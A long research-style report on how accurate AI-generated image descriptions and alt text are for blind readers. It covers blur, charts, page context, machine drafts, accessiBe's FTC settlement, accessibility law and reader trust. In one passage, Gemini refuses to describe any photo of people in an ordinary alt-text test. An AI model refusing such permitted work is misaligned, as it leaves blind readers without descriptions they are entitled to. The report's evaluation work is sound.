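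If 5% of a person's product photos are flawed, GPT-4.1 would be wrong on about 2.7% of all the photos. If two-thirds are flawed, it would be wrong on about 17%. The second mix is plausible. Garg and colleagues started from 14,398 photos taken by blind people that showed text and that most workers could describe. At least four of five workers saw the same flaw in 5,432 of them, and only 2,599 were nearly free of flaws.

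The two tests also required different amounts of detail. "A person holding a can in a kitchen" could closely match the reference for a film scene, but a person with a food allergy needs to know which can it is. Blur makes fine print unreadable well before it hides the shape of the can.

#### Whether newer models cope better with blur

Garg and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) tested newer ones, including Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's Sol. The researchers showed each model greyscale photos at increasing levels of blur, asked it to name the object from a list of 16 classes, and compared its answers with those of four people with normal vision. Blur made every model less accurate. In seven models, including those three, accuracy fell about as much as it did in people, and no model tolerated more blur than people did.

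The models and the people also failed on some of the same photos. The researchers measured this overlap with kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for full agreement. Kappa was at most 0.35 between a model and the people, and 0.40 between two people.

A model that copes with blur as well as a person should get most of Garg's flawed photos right, since sighted workers could describe them. But telling a bottle from a chair is much easier than reading the label to identify the medicine inside, so this result does not show that newer models have closed the gap. Garg's team could also look up products online when deciding on the right answers, which the models could not do.

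Newer models handle curved surfaces better. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, cite an earlier test of two tools for blind people, the Seeing AI app and OrCam, a wearable camera. The tools read every word in printed matter such as magazines but only 13% of the words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. In Garg's clear photos, GPT-4.1 correctly identified 98.8% of products with a rounded label and 98.3% of those with neither a rounded label nor a large panel of text. Naming a product takes less reading than copying out its whole label, but the gap between 13% and 98.8% is still large.

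### One photo, several error rates

A model's reliability can also vary between questions about the same photo. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app based on GPT-4o for two weeks in late 2024. The app wrote a one-sentence description of each photo, and the person could then ask questions about it. The researchers collected 551 entries and checked the answers against the photos.

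The researchers found no invented content in 91.8% of the first descriptions, one invention in 7.5% and two or more in 0.7%. In an earlier study of an older Microsoft captioning model, they judged that only 32% of the descriptions matched what a person would say. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the newer score ignores omissions, but they suggest a large improvement.

The follow-up answers were much worse. Of 549 questions answerable from the photo, the app gave false information in response to 22.2% and declined to answer another 10.8%.

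| Question about | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Visual features, such as a shirt's color | 86 | 77.1% correct |
| Whether something is so, such as whether two men are in the photo | 104 | 68.3% correct |
| What an object is | 121 | 57.9% correct |
| What a text or graphic contains | 156 | 34.6% false or partly false, 17.9% declined |

The first sentence can describe anything in the picture, and it tends to describe what is obvious. Answering a question requires a particular detail. Someone who asks how many minutes a meal needs in the oven wants one small number from the back of the box, and a wrong number sounds as plausible as the right one. The 91.8% is therefore a fair guide to short alt text for a photo, but it does not apply to a tool that reads out labels.

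### Charts

Charts are made up almost entirely of the small numbers and labels that models get wrong in photos. *A Systematic Survey on Image Description Techniques for STEM Domains* (2026) reports that models that do well on charts with a single line often do poorly on charts with several, and sometimes repeat the same description for different data series.

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *ChartFI*, tested seven models on 896 charts from scientific papers. They deliberately removed simple charts, and two-thirds of those that remained combined several charts in one figure. The researchers divided each model's description into single statements and calculated the share without errors:

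faithfulness = 1 − (wrong statements ÷ all statements)

The last column of the table, calculated from their results, gives the chance that at least one statement in a ten-statement description is wrong, if errors occur independently. For GPT-5.4 this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

| Model | Correct statements | Ten-statement descriptions with an error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.0% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 42% |
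| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.1% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73.5% | 95% |

A model can thus get 95% of its statements right and still make a mistake in two of every five descriptions. The true share of descriptions with an error is probably lower, because errors cluster: one misread axis can make several statements wrong. But the checker was another multimodal model, which may have missed some errors. It caught 88% of those that Wang and colleagues identified in a sample of 16 descriptions.

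The descriptions also left out a lot. Wang and colleagues scored how well each description's points matched those in a reference that three of them had checked. No model scored above 0.34, where 1 is a perfect match, partly because the reference drew on the text of the scientific paper, while the models saw only the chart.

Eliza, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?*, checked numbers instead of statements. They had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout describe 102 charts, some with the underlying data or a written description. The models had to label each claim as taken directly from the material, derived from it or speculative. Of 4,210 numbers in the "direct" claims, 77.5% matched the source data to within 2% or half a unit, whichever was larger. GPT-5.4 reached 79.0%, compared with 95% in the other test.

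GPT-5.4's actual error rate on numbers could be higher or lower than a fifth. The prompt allowed models to label some calculations as direct, so a correct difference between two bars could count as a mismatch because it appeared nowhere in the data. But a correct number attached to the wrong country still counted as a match. Numbers are also harder to get right than statements such as "sales rose after 2015", which a model can get right without reading any value exactly.

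Giving the models the underlying data or description along with the picture raised the share of matching numbers by 4.5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 6.6 for Llama. The gain for Gemini was small and uncertain. When the models had this material, adding the picture did not reliably help. It therefore makes sense for an author who still has the spreadsheet behind a chart to give it to the model, with or without the picture.

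People do not always describe such figures better than software. In *How University Disability Services Professionals Write Image Descriptions for HCI Figures* (2026), experts in human-computer interaction rated descriptions of research figures on five criteria, and scored text that professionals had written with AI help higher on all five than text that people had written alone. Because a person was still involved, this is evidence for using AI to help with a draft that a person then finishes.

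### Screenshots and languages other than English

The evidence on screenshots is much thinner, although people post many of them. Garg and colleagues removed photos of computer screens from their test because the right answers were too hard to verify. Eight of the 20 people in Gonzalez Penuela's study photographed their screens when their screen readers failed, but the researchers sorted the app's answers by type of question, not by what the photo showed.

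Their finding that 34.6% of answers for text and graphics contained false information is a poor guide to screenshots, because it comes from an older model and photos taken by hand. Screenshots are sharp, straight and complete, so they have none of the flaws that Garg and colleagues studied. But a screenshot may contain dozens of small pieces of text, and a description has to select from them. A current model will probably copy the words correctly from a screenshot of a single post. For a crowded settings page, the follow-up questions in Gonzalez Penuela's study are a better comparison, because the reader wants one particular detail.

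Leotta and colleagues tested only English descriptions, although the students who rated them were at an Italian university. Garg and colleagues also worked in English, mostly with American products. They expect the models to do worse on products from non-English-speaking countries, because those products rarely appear on the American and English-language pages that probably supplied most of the training data, but they did not test this.

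To describe a picture for an Italian reader, a model has to write good Italian and also recognize, for example, an Italian brand of biscuits on the table. It could do either without the other. Microsoft's list of more than 80 languages for its alt text covers the languages in which the software can write. An author in Naples cannot tell from that list, or from an accuracy figure measured on American groceries, how often the description will name the right biscuits.

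## Accurate descriptions that miss the point of the image

A model may correctly identify the brand of Italian biscuits in a photo, but the brand name may still be the wrong alt text if the photo illustrates an article about a strike at the factory or links to a shop's checkout. Accessibility standards base alt text on the image's purpose on its page, which an accurate description can fail to convey.

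### Equivalent purpose

WCAG, the guidelines most accessibility laws rely on, sets out testable requirements called success criteria. Criterion 1.1.1 requires images and other non-text content to have a text alternative that "serves the equivalent purpose". It belongs to Level A, the most basic of three levels, and a site must meet every Level A criterion that applies to it before it can claim conformance at any level.

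W3C's *Understanding SC 1.1.1 Non-text Content (Level A)* explains the criterion with a photograph of two leaders shaking hands. In a news story about a summit, the alt text names the leaders and describes the handshake. On a website about the subtleties of diplomacy, the alt text also gives the date, and a second, longer description covers the room, the leaders' expressions and the other people present. In another example, a picture of the world used as a link has the alt text "International Travel" on a travel site and "International Campuses" on a university's site.

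Neither of those texts mentions a globe. "A globe showing Europe and Africa" might describe the picture accurately, but it would fail the criterion on both sites because the listener wouldn't learn where the link goes.

The criterion makes exceptions for some kinds of content. A work of art intended as a visual experience needs at least a label that identifies it. So does a picture in a test if describing it in text would invalidate the test, as in an exercise in visual skill. Pure decoration needs only an empty alt attribute, and W3C counts writing "spacer" or "image" there as a failure.

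### One portrait on three pages

Michael Avedon photographed Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who sat on the US Supreme Court from 1993 to 2020. According to Visie's *Michael Avedon, Photographer, New York*, the portrait is a black-and-white close-up against a gray background. Soft, even light brings out the texture of her skin and clothing. She wears dark-rimmed glasses and a detailed necklace, and her brow is slightly furrowed.

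The same portrait could appear in a history of the court, a photography lesson about lighting, or the banner of a law library's website.

| Page | Why the portrait is there | Alt text |
|---|---|---|
| Court history | To show which justice the paragraph is about | "Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg" |
| Photography lesson | To show what soft light does to a face | "Black-and-white close-up of Ruth Bader Ginsburg against plain gray. Soft, even light shows the texture of her skin and clothing." |
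| Library banner | To fill the space above the menu | Empty (`alt=""`) |

A model that withholds names might describe a portrait of a justice as "A black-and-white close-up of an older woman wearing dark-rimmed glasses and a necklace". The description is accurate wherever the picture appears, but it wouldn't tell someone reading a court history which justice the portrait shows, or tell a photography student anything about the light. If a library's site showed the portrait on every page, a visitor using a screen reader would hear the description each time before getting to content such as the opening hours.

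The right alt text can differ even on the same page, depending on whether the image has a caption or a link. If the court history has a visible caption with Ginsburg's name, the alt text should not repeat it, and "Close-up of her in dark-rimmed glasses, with a slightly furrowed brow" would be better. If the library's banner links to an exhibition about her, the alt text should be the exhibition's name.

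The banner is also the most debatable of the three. W3C's example of decoration is a swirl in the corner of a page, and a famous judge's face is less clearly decorative. If the library chose her portrait to say something about itself, the alt text should name her. The pixels would be the same if the portrait were only decoration, so only the library can decide.

ASTHO's *Alt Text & Long Description Techniques for Image Accessibility*, a guide from an association of US public health officials, applies the same exercise to a real portrait of Joycelyn Elders. On a profile of her, the alt text is "Joycelyn Elders, MD". On a page about people of color in public health, it adds that she was the first Black Surgeon General of the United States. In a list of Surgeons General, it gives her years in office, 1993–1994. None of the three describes what she looks like, and the portrait alone doesn't show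 the added facts.

Teachers face the same problem. Penn State's *Alt Text Examples* accepts "Portrait of George Washington" for a history or political science course, but suggests that an art history course may need more. UALR Exhibits' *Ruth Bader Ginsburg* uses a different photograph of the justice, in her office, and asks students what she is doing and what they can learn about her from the room. The accompanying description says she is standing on a stool and looking at a book in front of full bookshelves. The description gives away the answer to the first question, but a blind student could not take part in the lesson without it. To answer the question about the room, the student would need to know about more than the bookshelves.

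### What the picture does not contain

Microsoft's generator for Word and PowerPoint works only from the image, so it could produce the right text for all three Ginsburg pages only by luck. A better model might recognize the justice, and its maker might let it name her, but the portrait still wouldn't show whether the page is about the court or the lighting.

Software could read some of the missing information from the same file, in the paragraph above the image, the caption or the destination of a link. Other information exists only in the author's head. For example, a picture may be on a slide because of a remark the speaker plans to make aloud.

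In *Beyond Alt Text* (2025), a post for the American Foundation for the Blind, Alex Katsarakes argues that AI models lack intention. A graph for a researcher, an artwork for a museum visitor and a meme on Instagram call for different language, tone and detail, and the page's author knows which reader to expect. Katsarakes wants software to suggest alt text and people to write it. The argument is weaker if the software can read the whole page, because the page gives some indication of the audience.

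### Giving the model the page

#### A small test with four photos

Craig Abbott of TetraLogical, an accessibility consultancy, asked five models for 10 to 20 words of alt text for each of four photos, first giving them the photo alone and then adding a paragraph about the page where it would appear (*Can generative AI write contextual text descriptions?*, 2025).

One photo showed the New York apartment building from the television series *Friends*. Without a paragraph of context, ChatGPT described a brown-brick corner building with fire escapes and a café, and only Google's Gemini mentioned the series. With a paragraph explaining that the photo was for a fan website, all five models named the series. Another photo showed protesters in Thailand giving a three-finger salute borrowed from *The Hunger Games*. Gemini refused to describe any photo of people. Of the other four models, only ChatGPT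 mentioned three fingers without the context. With it, all four described the salute, and two named Thailand.

The paragraph also introduced new faults:

- On a page about respecting people's pronouns, ChatGPT ended its description of a smiling person with a sentence about how inclusive language fosters dignity. That was the page's message, and it isn't in the photo.
- MiniCPM, a small open model, was given a photo of the replica Statue of Liberty in Las Vegas. It summarized the paragraph about the hotel, including a Brooklyn Bridge that no other model reported in the photo.
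- Claude placed Central Perk in the photo of the apartment building. That café exists only in the series, and the paragraph had not mentioned it.

Abbott ran 40 tests on models that now have much stronger successors, so the results can't show how often any of this happens today. They do show that a model given the page as context may repeat the page's text in the alt text, so that the listener hears it twice, or may describe something as visible in the image because the page makes it likely.

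#### Online shops

Leonardi, Manca and Paternò (2026), researchers at Italy's National Research Council, ran a larger test in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Alt-Text Evaluation in E-Commerce*. They built a tool that gives GPT-4o a product image, its existing alt text, the page's title and description, and paragraphs, headings and links from up to five levels away in the page's structure. The tool prompts GPT-4o to write new alt text that follows W3C's advice on short descriptions.

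The images came from saved pages of eBay, Amazon, Etsy, Decathlon and Nike. Sixteen master's students in digital humanities, who had attended a 90-minute lecture on accessibility, rated each shop's existing alt text from 1 to 5 and wrote their own version. They then rated the model's text. This produced 494 assessments of 157 images.

| The model's text, compared with the shop's | Assessments | Share |
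|---|---|---|
| Better | 220 | 44.5% |
| Same score | 181 | 36.6% |
| Worse | 93 | 18.8% |

The average score rose from about 2.7 to 3.3. The sum of the scores rose by 23.4%, which the paper's discussion misreports as the share of cases in which the students preferred the model's text.

Some of the gain came from replacing text that was barely alt text. One shop's text for a pair of boots was "*unspecified-8553119*", which scored 1. The model's replacement, "Quechua Men's MH100 Waterproof Mid Hiking Boots, black and blue, waterproof design", scored 5. Where a shop had already described the product, the model could make the text worse. "Red and gray backpack on a white background" scored 4, while the model's version, which gave the backpack's brand, model name and capacity before the colors, scored 3.

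The boots text is not very good either by the standard of Leonardi and colleagues, who follow W3C's advice that alt text for a product photo should describe what the photo shows that isn't already in the page's text. Shops normally print the product's name beside the photo, so the listener hears it twice, and "waterproof" appears twice in the alt text itself. The photo adds only the colors, black and blue.

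The model also never left a description empty, and its shortest was 11 characters. The students sometimes left one empty, mostly when the image shared a link with text that gave the same information. On a page with dozens of product photos, a model that always writes a description gives blind readers a good deal more to listen to.

The researchers then ran the model twice more, once with only the picture and once with only the page. They scored every text with CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well words match an image. When the model had both the picture and the page, its scores were most like those it got from the picture alone, while the students' scores were most like those it got from the page alone. This suggests that people start from what the page is about, while the model mainly describes the picture even when it has the page. The differences were small, and the researchers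 compared only the pattern of scores, not the content of the texts.

Several features of the study limit what it shows about purpose:

- The students never rated the descriptions that the model wrote without the page, so the improvement may owe more to GPT-4o's ability to describe pictures than to the context. Leonardi and colleagues do cite an earlier test of a Chrome extension in which people rated descriptions written with page context as more relevant and accurate.
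- The students knew which text was the machine's.
- None of the raters was recruited as a blind or low-vision reader, and the researchers name this as work still to do.
- The students often disagreed with each other. The correlation between their ratings was 0.48, where 1 would mean that they ranked the texts identically.

If people who have had the same lecture and are looking at the same page disagree as much as that last figure shows, the "equivalent purpose" criterion leaves considerable room for judgment, and several different texts can be right for one image.

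GPT-4o was more useful as a checker. When the researchers had it grade the shops' existing texts, it flagged 39 of the 45 that the students had, on average, found inadequate and wrongly flagged 5 of the 112 they had found adequate. Ordinary accessibility checkers can't make this kind of judgment. A website owner could use a model to make a short list of doubtful descriptions for a person to rewrite.

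### Authors who start from a machine draft

The writer of a document knows why each picture is there, so it seems sensible for software to draft the alt text and the writer to add the picture's purpose. Microsoft researchers Mack, Cutrell and colleagues (2021) tested this arrangement in *Designing Tools for High-Quality Alt Text Authoring* with 12 sighted Microsoft employees, using images from the employees' own PowerPoint slides where possible. Half of the employees had written alt text in PowerPoint before.

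The authors described images in a copy of PowerPoint's alt text pane, first in an empty box and then in one that already held PowerPoint's automatic text. The researchers compared 24 pairs of descriptions, two images for each author, on a scale from 1 (irrelevant or inaccurate) to 4 (almost everything described).

Descriptions written from scratch averaged 2.96, and those that started from the machine's draft averaged 2.38. The draft never led to a better description.

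The image that every author described showed a young person with an espresso at a table. PowerPoint's draft was "A person sitting on a table". Starting from an empty box, one author mentioned the woman's dark curly hair, glasses and espresso cup, and said she was sitting at a coffee table with her head leaning on her hand. Starting from the draft, the same author wrote "A young female person sitting on a table, smiling at the camera." This version left out most of the detail and repeated the draft's error of placing her on the table.

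#### Why the drafts pulled the authors down

Most of the authors who commented on the drafts' quality put them between "usually unhelpful" and "totally wrong". Yet eight of the 12 authors wanted PowerPoint to keep offering drafts, and nine liked having a starting point.

Authors seem to have taken the draft as the standard for how much to write. One author wrote one or two sentences per image when starting from scratch but only one when editing a draft, because the drafts were single sentences and nothing suggested that more was expected. Another wrote more vaguely because the drafts were vague. Mack and colleagues concluded that authors treated the machine's text as a "gold standard", although it was meant as a last resort.

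Eight of 11 authors rated the draft "a person sitting on a table" as acceptable, but all six screen reader users the researchers interviewed rejected it. One author accepted "A large crowd of people" for a photo of a festival where everyone wore red and white, though the same author had mentioned the clothes when writing from scratch.

The drafts had one good effect, judging by the preferences of the people Bennett and colleagues interviewed. Every author gave the person with the espresso a gender when writing from scratch, but authors often left it out when editing a draft that said "person".

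The empty box always came first in the study, so some authors may have been tired of describing the same picture. More detailed descriptions score higher on the scale, but a short one can serve its purpose. Of the two most popular descriptions of the espresso photo, three screen reader users preferred the long one and two the short one. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study had only 12 authors, all from one technology company. But neither tiredness nor the scale explains why so many authors approved a sentence that placed the person on the table.

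#### Knowing the purpose and writing it down

Half of the screen reader users said that alt text must include the image's purpose in the presentation. One kept returning to why the author had picked the image. Only two authors, both experienced, said that their description would depend on the message they wanted to convey, so an author who knows why a picture is there may still describe only what it shows.

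Some of the readers also wanted descriptions to go beyond the author's purpose. One preferred too much detail to too little, because a reader can skip the rest of a description but can't recover what it leaves out. Another called images that add nothing to the slide "clutter". A reader of the court history may well be curious about Ginsburg's expression, although the page uses her portrait only to identify her. Equivalent purpose is therefore a minimum, because readers may be interested in an image for different reasons than the author had for including it.

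Mack and colleagues also tried asking authors directly for an image's purpose. They built two versions of the pane that prompted authors for the main subject, the setting and anything else the reader should take away, or, for charts, the main message. At least one of the new versions produced a better description than PowerPoint's usual pane for 12 of 24 images. For nine there was no difference, and for three the usual pane did better. Beginners tended to prefer a separate box for each question, while experienced authors preferred a single box with the suggestions listed above it.

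#### Better drafts

In 2021, PowerPoint's drafts of alternative text were often a few vague words. Current models write full, mostly accurate sentences about ordinary photos, so the old result may not apply to them. Nobody appears to have repeated the controlled comparison with drafts from these models.

The available evidence points to a benefit for authors who check carefully. The professionals who described research figures with AI help produced better text than people working alone. Staff at Te Papa, New Zealand's national museum, tested AI-written descriptions of objects in its collection. *Gen AI collection descriptions* (2025) reports that every description needed some human work before publication, and staff sometimes had to open a high-resolution image to confirm an inscription. Still, one of them found it easier to cut a sentence than to write one. But these people describe things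 for a living, and the typical author of a slide deck is more like the employees in Mack's study.

If a hurried author accepts whatever draft appears, a better draft clearly helps the reader, who gets "A young woman with curly hair drinks espresso at a café table" instead of "A person sitting on a table". But an author who would have rewritten "A line chart of revenue" may leave a well-written paragraph alone because it looks finished, and then the reader never learns that the chart is on the slide because of the drop in 2016.

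Microsoft's design could lead to better or worse descriptions. On most computers the alt text box now starts empty, as in the condition that gave the better descriptions, but on Copilot+ PCs it already contains a draft, which the author can approve with one click. A third design, based on Mack's findings, would ask the author why the picture is there and give the model the answer before it writes anything.

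### What organizations may claim

Microsoft urges users to review and revise its automatically generated alt text, especially for sensitive or specialized content, and recommends descriptions written by people for critical uses. It also tells users not to rely on the feature for legal, medical, financial or employment-related decisions. This leaves responsibility for the text with whoever publishes the document.

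#### The case against accessiBe

Another company, accessiBe, promised much more for accessWidget, its plug-in that changes how a website behaves while someone is visiting it. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint* quotes the company's advertising, which claimed that installing one line of code would make a site meet 30% of WCAG's requirements immediately and that AI would take care of the other 70% within 48 hours. In a demonstration video, the company said that the product automatically provided "accurate alternative text" for images. The price for a site of under 1,000 pages was $490 a year.

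The FTC's complaint alleges that accessiBe's widget failed to make basic parts of some websites, including images, comply. The law firm Hinckley Allen cites a product photo labeled "img_4534 scaled". In *FTC proposes $1 million fine against accessiBe over misleading AI accessibility claims*, Silktide, which also sells accessibility software, quotes the FTC's allegation that accessiBe's own testers found errors on nearly all the websites they checked, including inaccurate alt text.

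The FTC announced a settlement with accessiBe in January 2025 and approved the final order that April. The company had to pay $1 million, and it may not claim that its automated products can make any website comply with WCAG, or keep it compliant, unless it has evidence. Each violation of the order can bring a civil penalty of up to $51,744. Because the case settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

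The order does not forbid automatic alt text or claims about it. A company could still say that its software describes photos and publish the error rate, but it can't promise WCAG compliance without evidence. That promise is hard to keep because, according to the FTC's complaint, every element of a site has to satisfy every relevant criterion.

The average home page in WebAIM's 2026 scan had 66.6 images. If software wrote suitable text for 99% of images and its errors were independent, the chance that all 67 images on a page had suitable text would be 0.99⁶⁷, or about 51%. At 95%, it would be about 3%. Real errors cluster, so more pages would be free of errors than this calculation predicts, but even a small error rate per image would leave many sites with at least one unsuitable description.

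#### The dates in US and European law

In the United States, Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act covers state and local governments, including public schools and universities. A rule from 2024 requires their websites and apps to meet WCAG 2.1 at Level AA, which includes criterion 1.1.1. The first deadline was 24 April 2026. Four days before it, the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) moved both deadlines back by a year:

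- Governments with a population of 50,000 or more have until 26 April 2027.
- Smaller ones, and special district governments of any size, have until 26 April 2028.

The delay came partly because the Department of Justice had expected technology to take over more of the work. It wrote that generative AI "does not yet reliably automate the remediation of inaccessible content at scale", which covers every kind of repair, including tables and mathematical notation as well as alt text. Accessibility organizations had opposed any delay, arguing that even complex learning technology can be accessible if its designers plan for it from the start.

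The Department of Justice's ADA accessibility rule may not survive in its present form. In June 2026 the SBA Office of Advocacy, a US government office that represents small businesses, argued in *Advocacy Recommends That DOJ Withdraw ADA Accessibility Rule for Small Governments* that the rule exceeds the department's legal authority. Nordqvist's *Web accessibility is becoming a buying requirement for US government software* (2026) reports that the deadlines were still in place at the end of November and that the rule also covers content supplied by vendors. A city that buys a website with built-in automatic descriptions is therefore responsible for the content of those descriptions.

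The rule adopts the 2018 text of WCAG 2.1, which contains the words "equivalent purpose". The handshake and the picture of the world come from W3C's separate explanation, which W3C can revise at any time. The department also says that such changes leave governments unsure what they have to do, and it gives the explanation of criterion 1.1.1 as an example.

The European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025. It covers consumer products and services such as online shops, banking and e-books, in both the private and public sectors, and allows some older products and contracts until June 2030. The European technical standard that companies use to show compliance adopts WCAG's Level A and AA criteria for websites. An online shop that sells to EU consumers therefore has to consider, as an American city does, whether its alt text meets those criteria.

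#### Whether machine-written text can comply

Criterion 1.1.1 applies to the text, no matter who or what wrote it. If software gives a photo in a court history the alt text "Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg", the image passes. Machine-written text can therefore satisfy both laws for an individual image, and it will do so more often when the software can use the page as context, especially for simple product photos.

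An organization can't assume its whole site complies because it has installed a generator. Somebody has to look at the images, or at least a good sample of them, and decide whether each description serves the same purpose as the image. The US rule excuses failures that have only a minimal effect on access, so one clumsy description of a staff picnic is unlikely to matter much, but a wrong description of a map of polling places would matter more.

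AI can also make an organization less likely to check its image descriptions. Gorla (2026) warns in *Accessibility in the age of AI* that teams who give their AI agents instructions about accessibility may believe they no longer need people who understand accessibility. An honest statement would say that software drafts the descriptions and named staff review them, and would explain how a reader can report a bad one.

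## Readers who cannot check the description

Unlike an employee reviewing a machine's draft, a blind reader who meets the same text on a web page cannot compare it with the image and has to decide how much of it to believe. The reader may trust a description more or less than it deserves. Someone who believes "deer" when the photo shows the missing whippet will not look out for it, and someone who has given up on automatic text will skip an accurate description of the dog.

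People usually learn how far to trust a tool by noticing when it fails. If a navigation app sends a driver down a closed road, she finds out when she reaches the barrier. A blind reader who hears "two people at a table" for a photo of three people seldom learns about the third, so a wrong description can increase trust in the tool as much as a right one.

The wording of a description gives few clues that it is wrong. A multimodal model writes "a red collar" as fluently when the collar is blue as when it is red. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) gives the example of a model that misreads "6mg" as "8mg", both of which are plausible doses.

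### Facebook's two-week field test

In *Automatic Alt-text* (2017), Facebook reported on the concept tagger it had launched the year before. The researchers randomly split about 9,000 people who used the VoiceOver screen reader with Facebook's iPhone app into two groups. One group heard the automatic descriptions and the other used Facebook as before. The researchers collected two weeks of activity data and surveyed both groups.

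People who heard the descriptions reported that photos were easier to interpret and more engaging, and that Facebook was more useful. According to Schiller and Farivar, 23% of them said in the survey that it was somewhat easy to tell what recent photos were about, compared with 2% of the other group. They were also more likely to like or react to photos. Asked how the descriptions made them feel, they most often answered happy (29%), surprised (26%) and impressed (25%).

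Because Facebook assigned the groups at random, the descriptions probably caused most of the difference. Novelty may have caused some of it, since the people with descriptions knew that Facebook had turned on an experimental feature for them.

The survey asked whether photos were easy to understand, but respondents had no way of knowing whether they had understood them correctly. A description such as "Two people, smiling, outdoor" makes a photo easier to interpret even if the photo shows three people. Under Facebook's minimum precision, up to one in five reports of a concept could be wrong. People who react to more photos also have more chances to react to something that isn't there.

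### Explaining a wrong caption away

In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, published the same year, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues studied what blind people do with wrong captions. They sat with six blind Twitter users, who used their own phones to go through 14 tweets with images captioned by Microsoft's software. Six captions were mostly accurate, four left out something important and four were completely wrong. The researchers told the participants that an algorithm had written the captions and that some would be wrong. Many captions also carried a warning, such as "I'm not really confident, but I think it's".

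In one tweet, Hillary Clinton urged people to disprove opponents who might claim that "our best days are behind us". The photo showed her walking onto a stage in front of a crowd, but the software captioned it as a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant reasoned that the skateboarder must be an older man, which would fit the message. Another tweet linked to a New York Times article on why Italy isn't kinder to gay people. Its picture showed two copies of Michelangelo's *David*, one with an arm around the other. The caption described a person holding a tennis racquet, and one participant supposed that the person was a gay tennis player.

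The participants had noticed that the captions and tweets did not match, but they invented stories to connect them instead of suspecting the captions. They described more cautious habits to the researchers. The woman who pictured an older skateboarder said she trusted the captions only about 50% and never retweeted a photo without asking her daughter what it showed. But she said she would probably have just retweeted the Clinton tweet, and imagined friends asking why she was suddenly posting about politics.

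The participants also underestimated how wrong a caption could be. One said he would understand if the racquet turned out to be a beach ball or a badminton racquet. He did not consider that the picture might contain no sports equipment.

#### Wording the doubt

MacLeod and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 100 blind and visually impaired Twitter users in the United States. Each heard ten tweets with captions, and each caption began with a statement of the software's confidence. The researchers assigned respondents at random to one of four wordings.

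| | Stresses being right | Stresses being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| In numbers | "There's an 80% chance that's a cat" | "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's a cat" |
| In words | "I'm really confident that's a cat" | "There's a small chance I could be wrong, but I think that's a cat" |

Four of the captions fitted their tweets, four clashed with them and two fell in between. All four that clashed were at least partly wrong. Respondents who heard wording that stressed that a caption could be wrong trusted these four less (1.8 against 2.0 on a three-point scale) and found them less helpful for understanding the image (3.4 against 3.8 out of 5). Numbers and words worked equally well, and none of the wordings changed overall trust in the captions, which averaged 3.9 out of 5.

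The differences are small, but they are relevant to Facebook's decision to drop confidence ratings because the ratings made people trust the system less. MacLeod and colleagues argue that a reader should trust a doubtful caption less. In their experiment, the right wording lowered trust in captions that clashed with the tweet without lowering trust in the system as a whole.

The wording made people rely more on whether a caption suited its tweet, which doesn't show that the caption was true. Captions that fitted their tweets got higher helpfulness ratings when the wording stressed the chance of error (4.0 against 3.8), and MacLeod and colleagues count this as a success. But two of the four captions that fitted were also wrong. The software described floating otters as a bear in the water under a tweet about wildlife photos, and pasta with pesto as a plate of food with broccoli under a Whole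 Foods tweet about summer parties. Image software often goes wrong by reporting what usually appears in a given setting, and a reader who judges by the setting will miss those errors.

The confidence figures were also only partly useful. All four captions with a confidence of 25% or less were wrong, but so were two of the four with 94% or more. One of those two, at 98%, described a horse standing in a green field, when the photo showed an alligator crossing a golf course. In the group that heard doubt expressed in words, this caption began "There's no way I'm wrong about this", the phrase the researchers had chosen for any confidence above 85%. The researchers picked the tweets to cover extreme cases, so these counts don't show how often Microsoft's software was overconfident.

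### How often errors hurt people

The American Foundation for the Blind surveyed 1,735 people with and without disabilities in 2025. In *Innovation for Access*, Hanuschock and Silverman (2026) analyze the answers of the 622 who used AI to turn pictures into text or descriptions. Of the 290 who were blind or had low vision, 61 (21%) said an AI mistake had hurt them, compared with 29 (9%) of the 332 sighted users.

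One person used an AI tool to fill in tax forms that a screen reader could not read, and would have made serious mistakes if a human had not checked the information. Another asked how to use a tube of skin cream and got the answer "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". That was obviously wrong for a cream, but the error might not have been obvious with a bottle of pills.

Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that blind people suffer more harm because they cannot check a description by looking, and because they use the tools for riskier tasks such as reading medical or financial papers. Frequency of use probably matters too, since 51% of blind and low-vision users used AI descriptions at least once a day, compared with 9% of sighted users, and so had many more chances to meet a harmful error. The survey does not show how much of the difference in harm each cause explains. It also missed any harm that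 people never traced to a wrong description.

Most of the 622 users still thought well of the descriptions. They rated them as extremely accurate (8%), mostly accurate (57%), somewhat accurate (29%) or not at all accurate (1%), and the rest were unsure. Disabled users, most of whom were blind or had low vision, chose "mostly accurate" more often than nondisabled users (59% to 52%), perhaps because they know the tools better or notice fewer errors.

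The survey covers description tools of every kind, and alt text is only a small part of what people use them for. Among blind and low-vision users, 93% used AI to read text, 78% to describe photos and 76% to find out details such as what was in a can. The 21% is the share of people hurt at least once by any of these tools, not an error rate, and it would be a poor estimate of the harm from alt text on a friend's holiday photo.

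### How people check

*Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025) reports a separate survey of 106 people with visual impairments about their problems with AI tools. Inaccuracy was a major one, and many said they struggled to verify the tools' output.

Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024), in *Misfitting With AI*, asked 26 blind and low-vision people in the United States how they try to check AI descriptions. All of them used Seeing AI, and seven used Be My AI. Their main advice to newcomers was to experiment with the apps where a mistake would do no harm. Doing this a few times gives a user some idea of when to doubt an answer. One participant tried Be My AI in a familiar bar, and the app listed brands that the bar did not sell.

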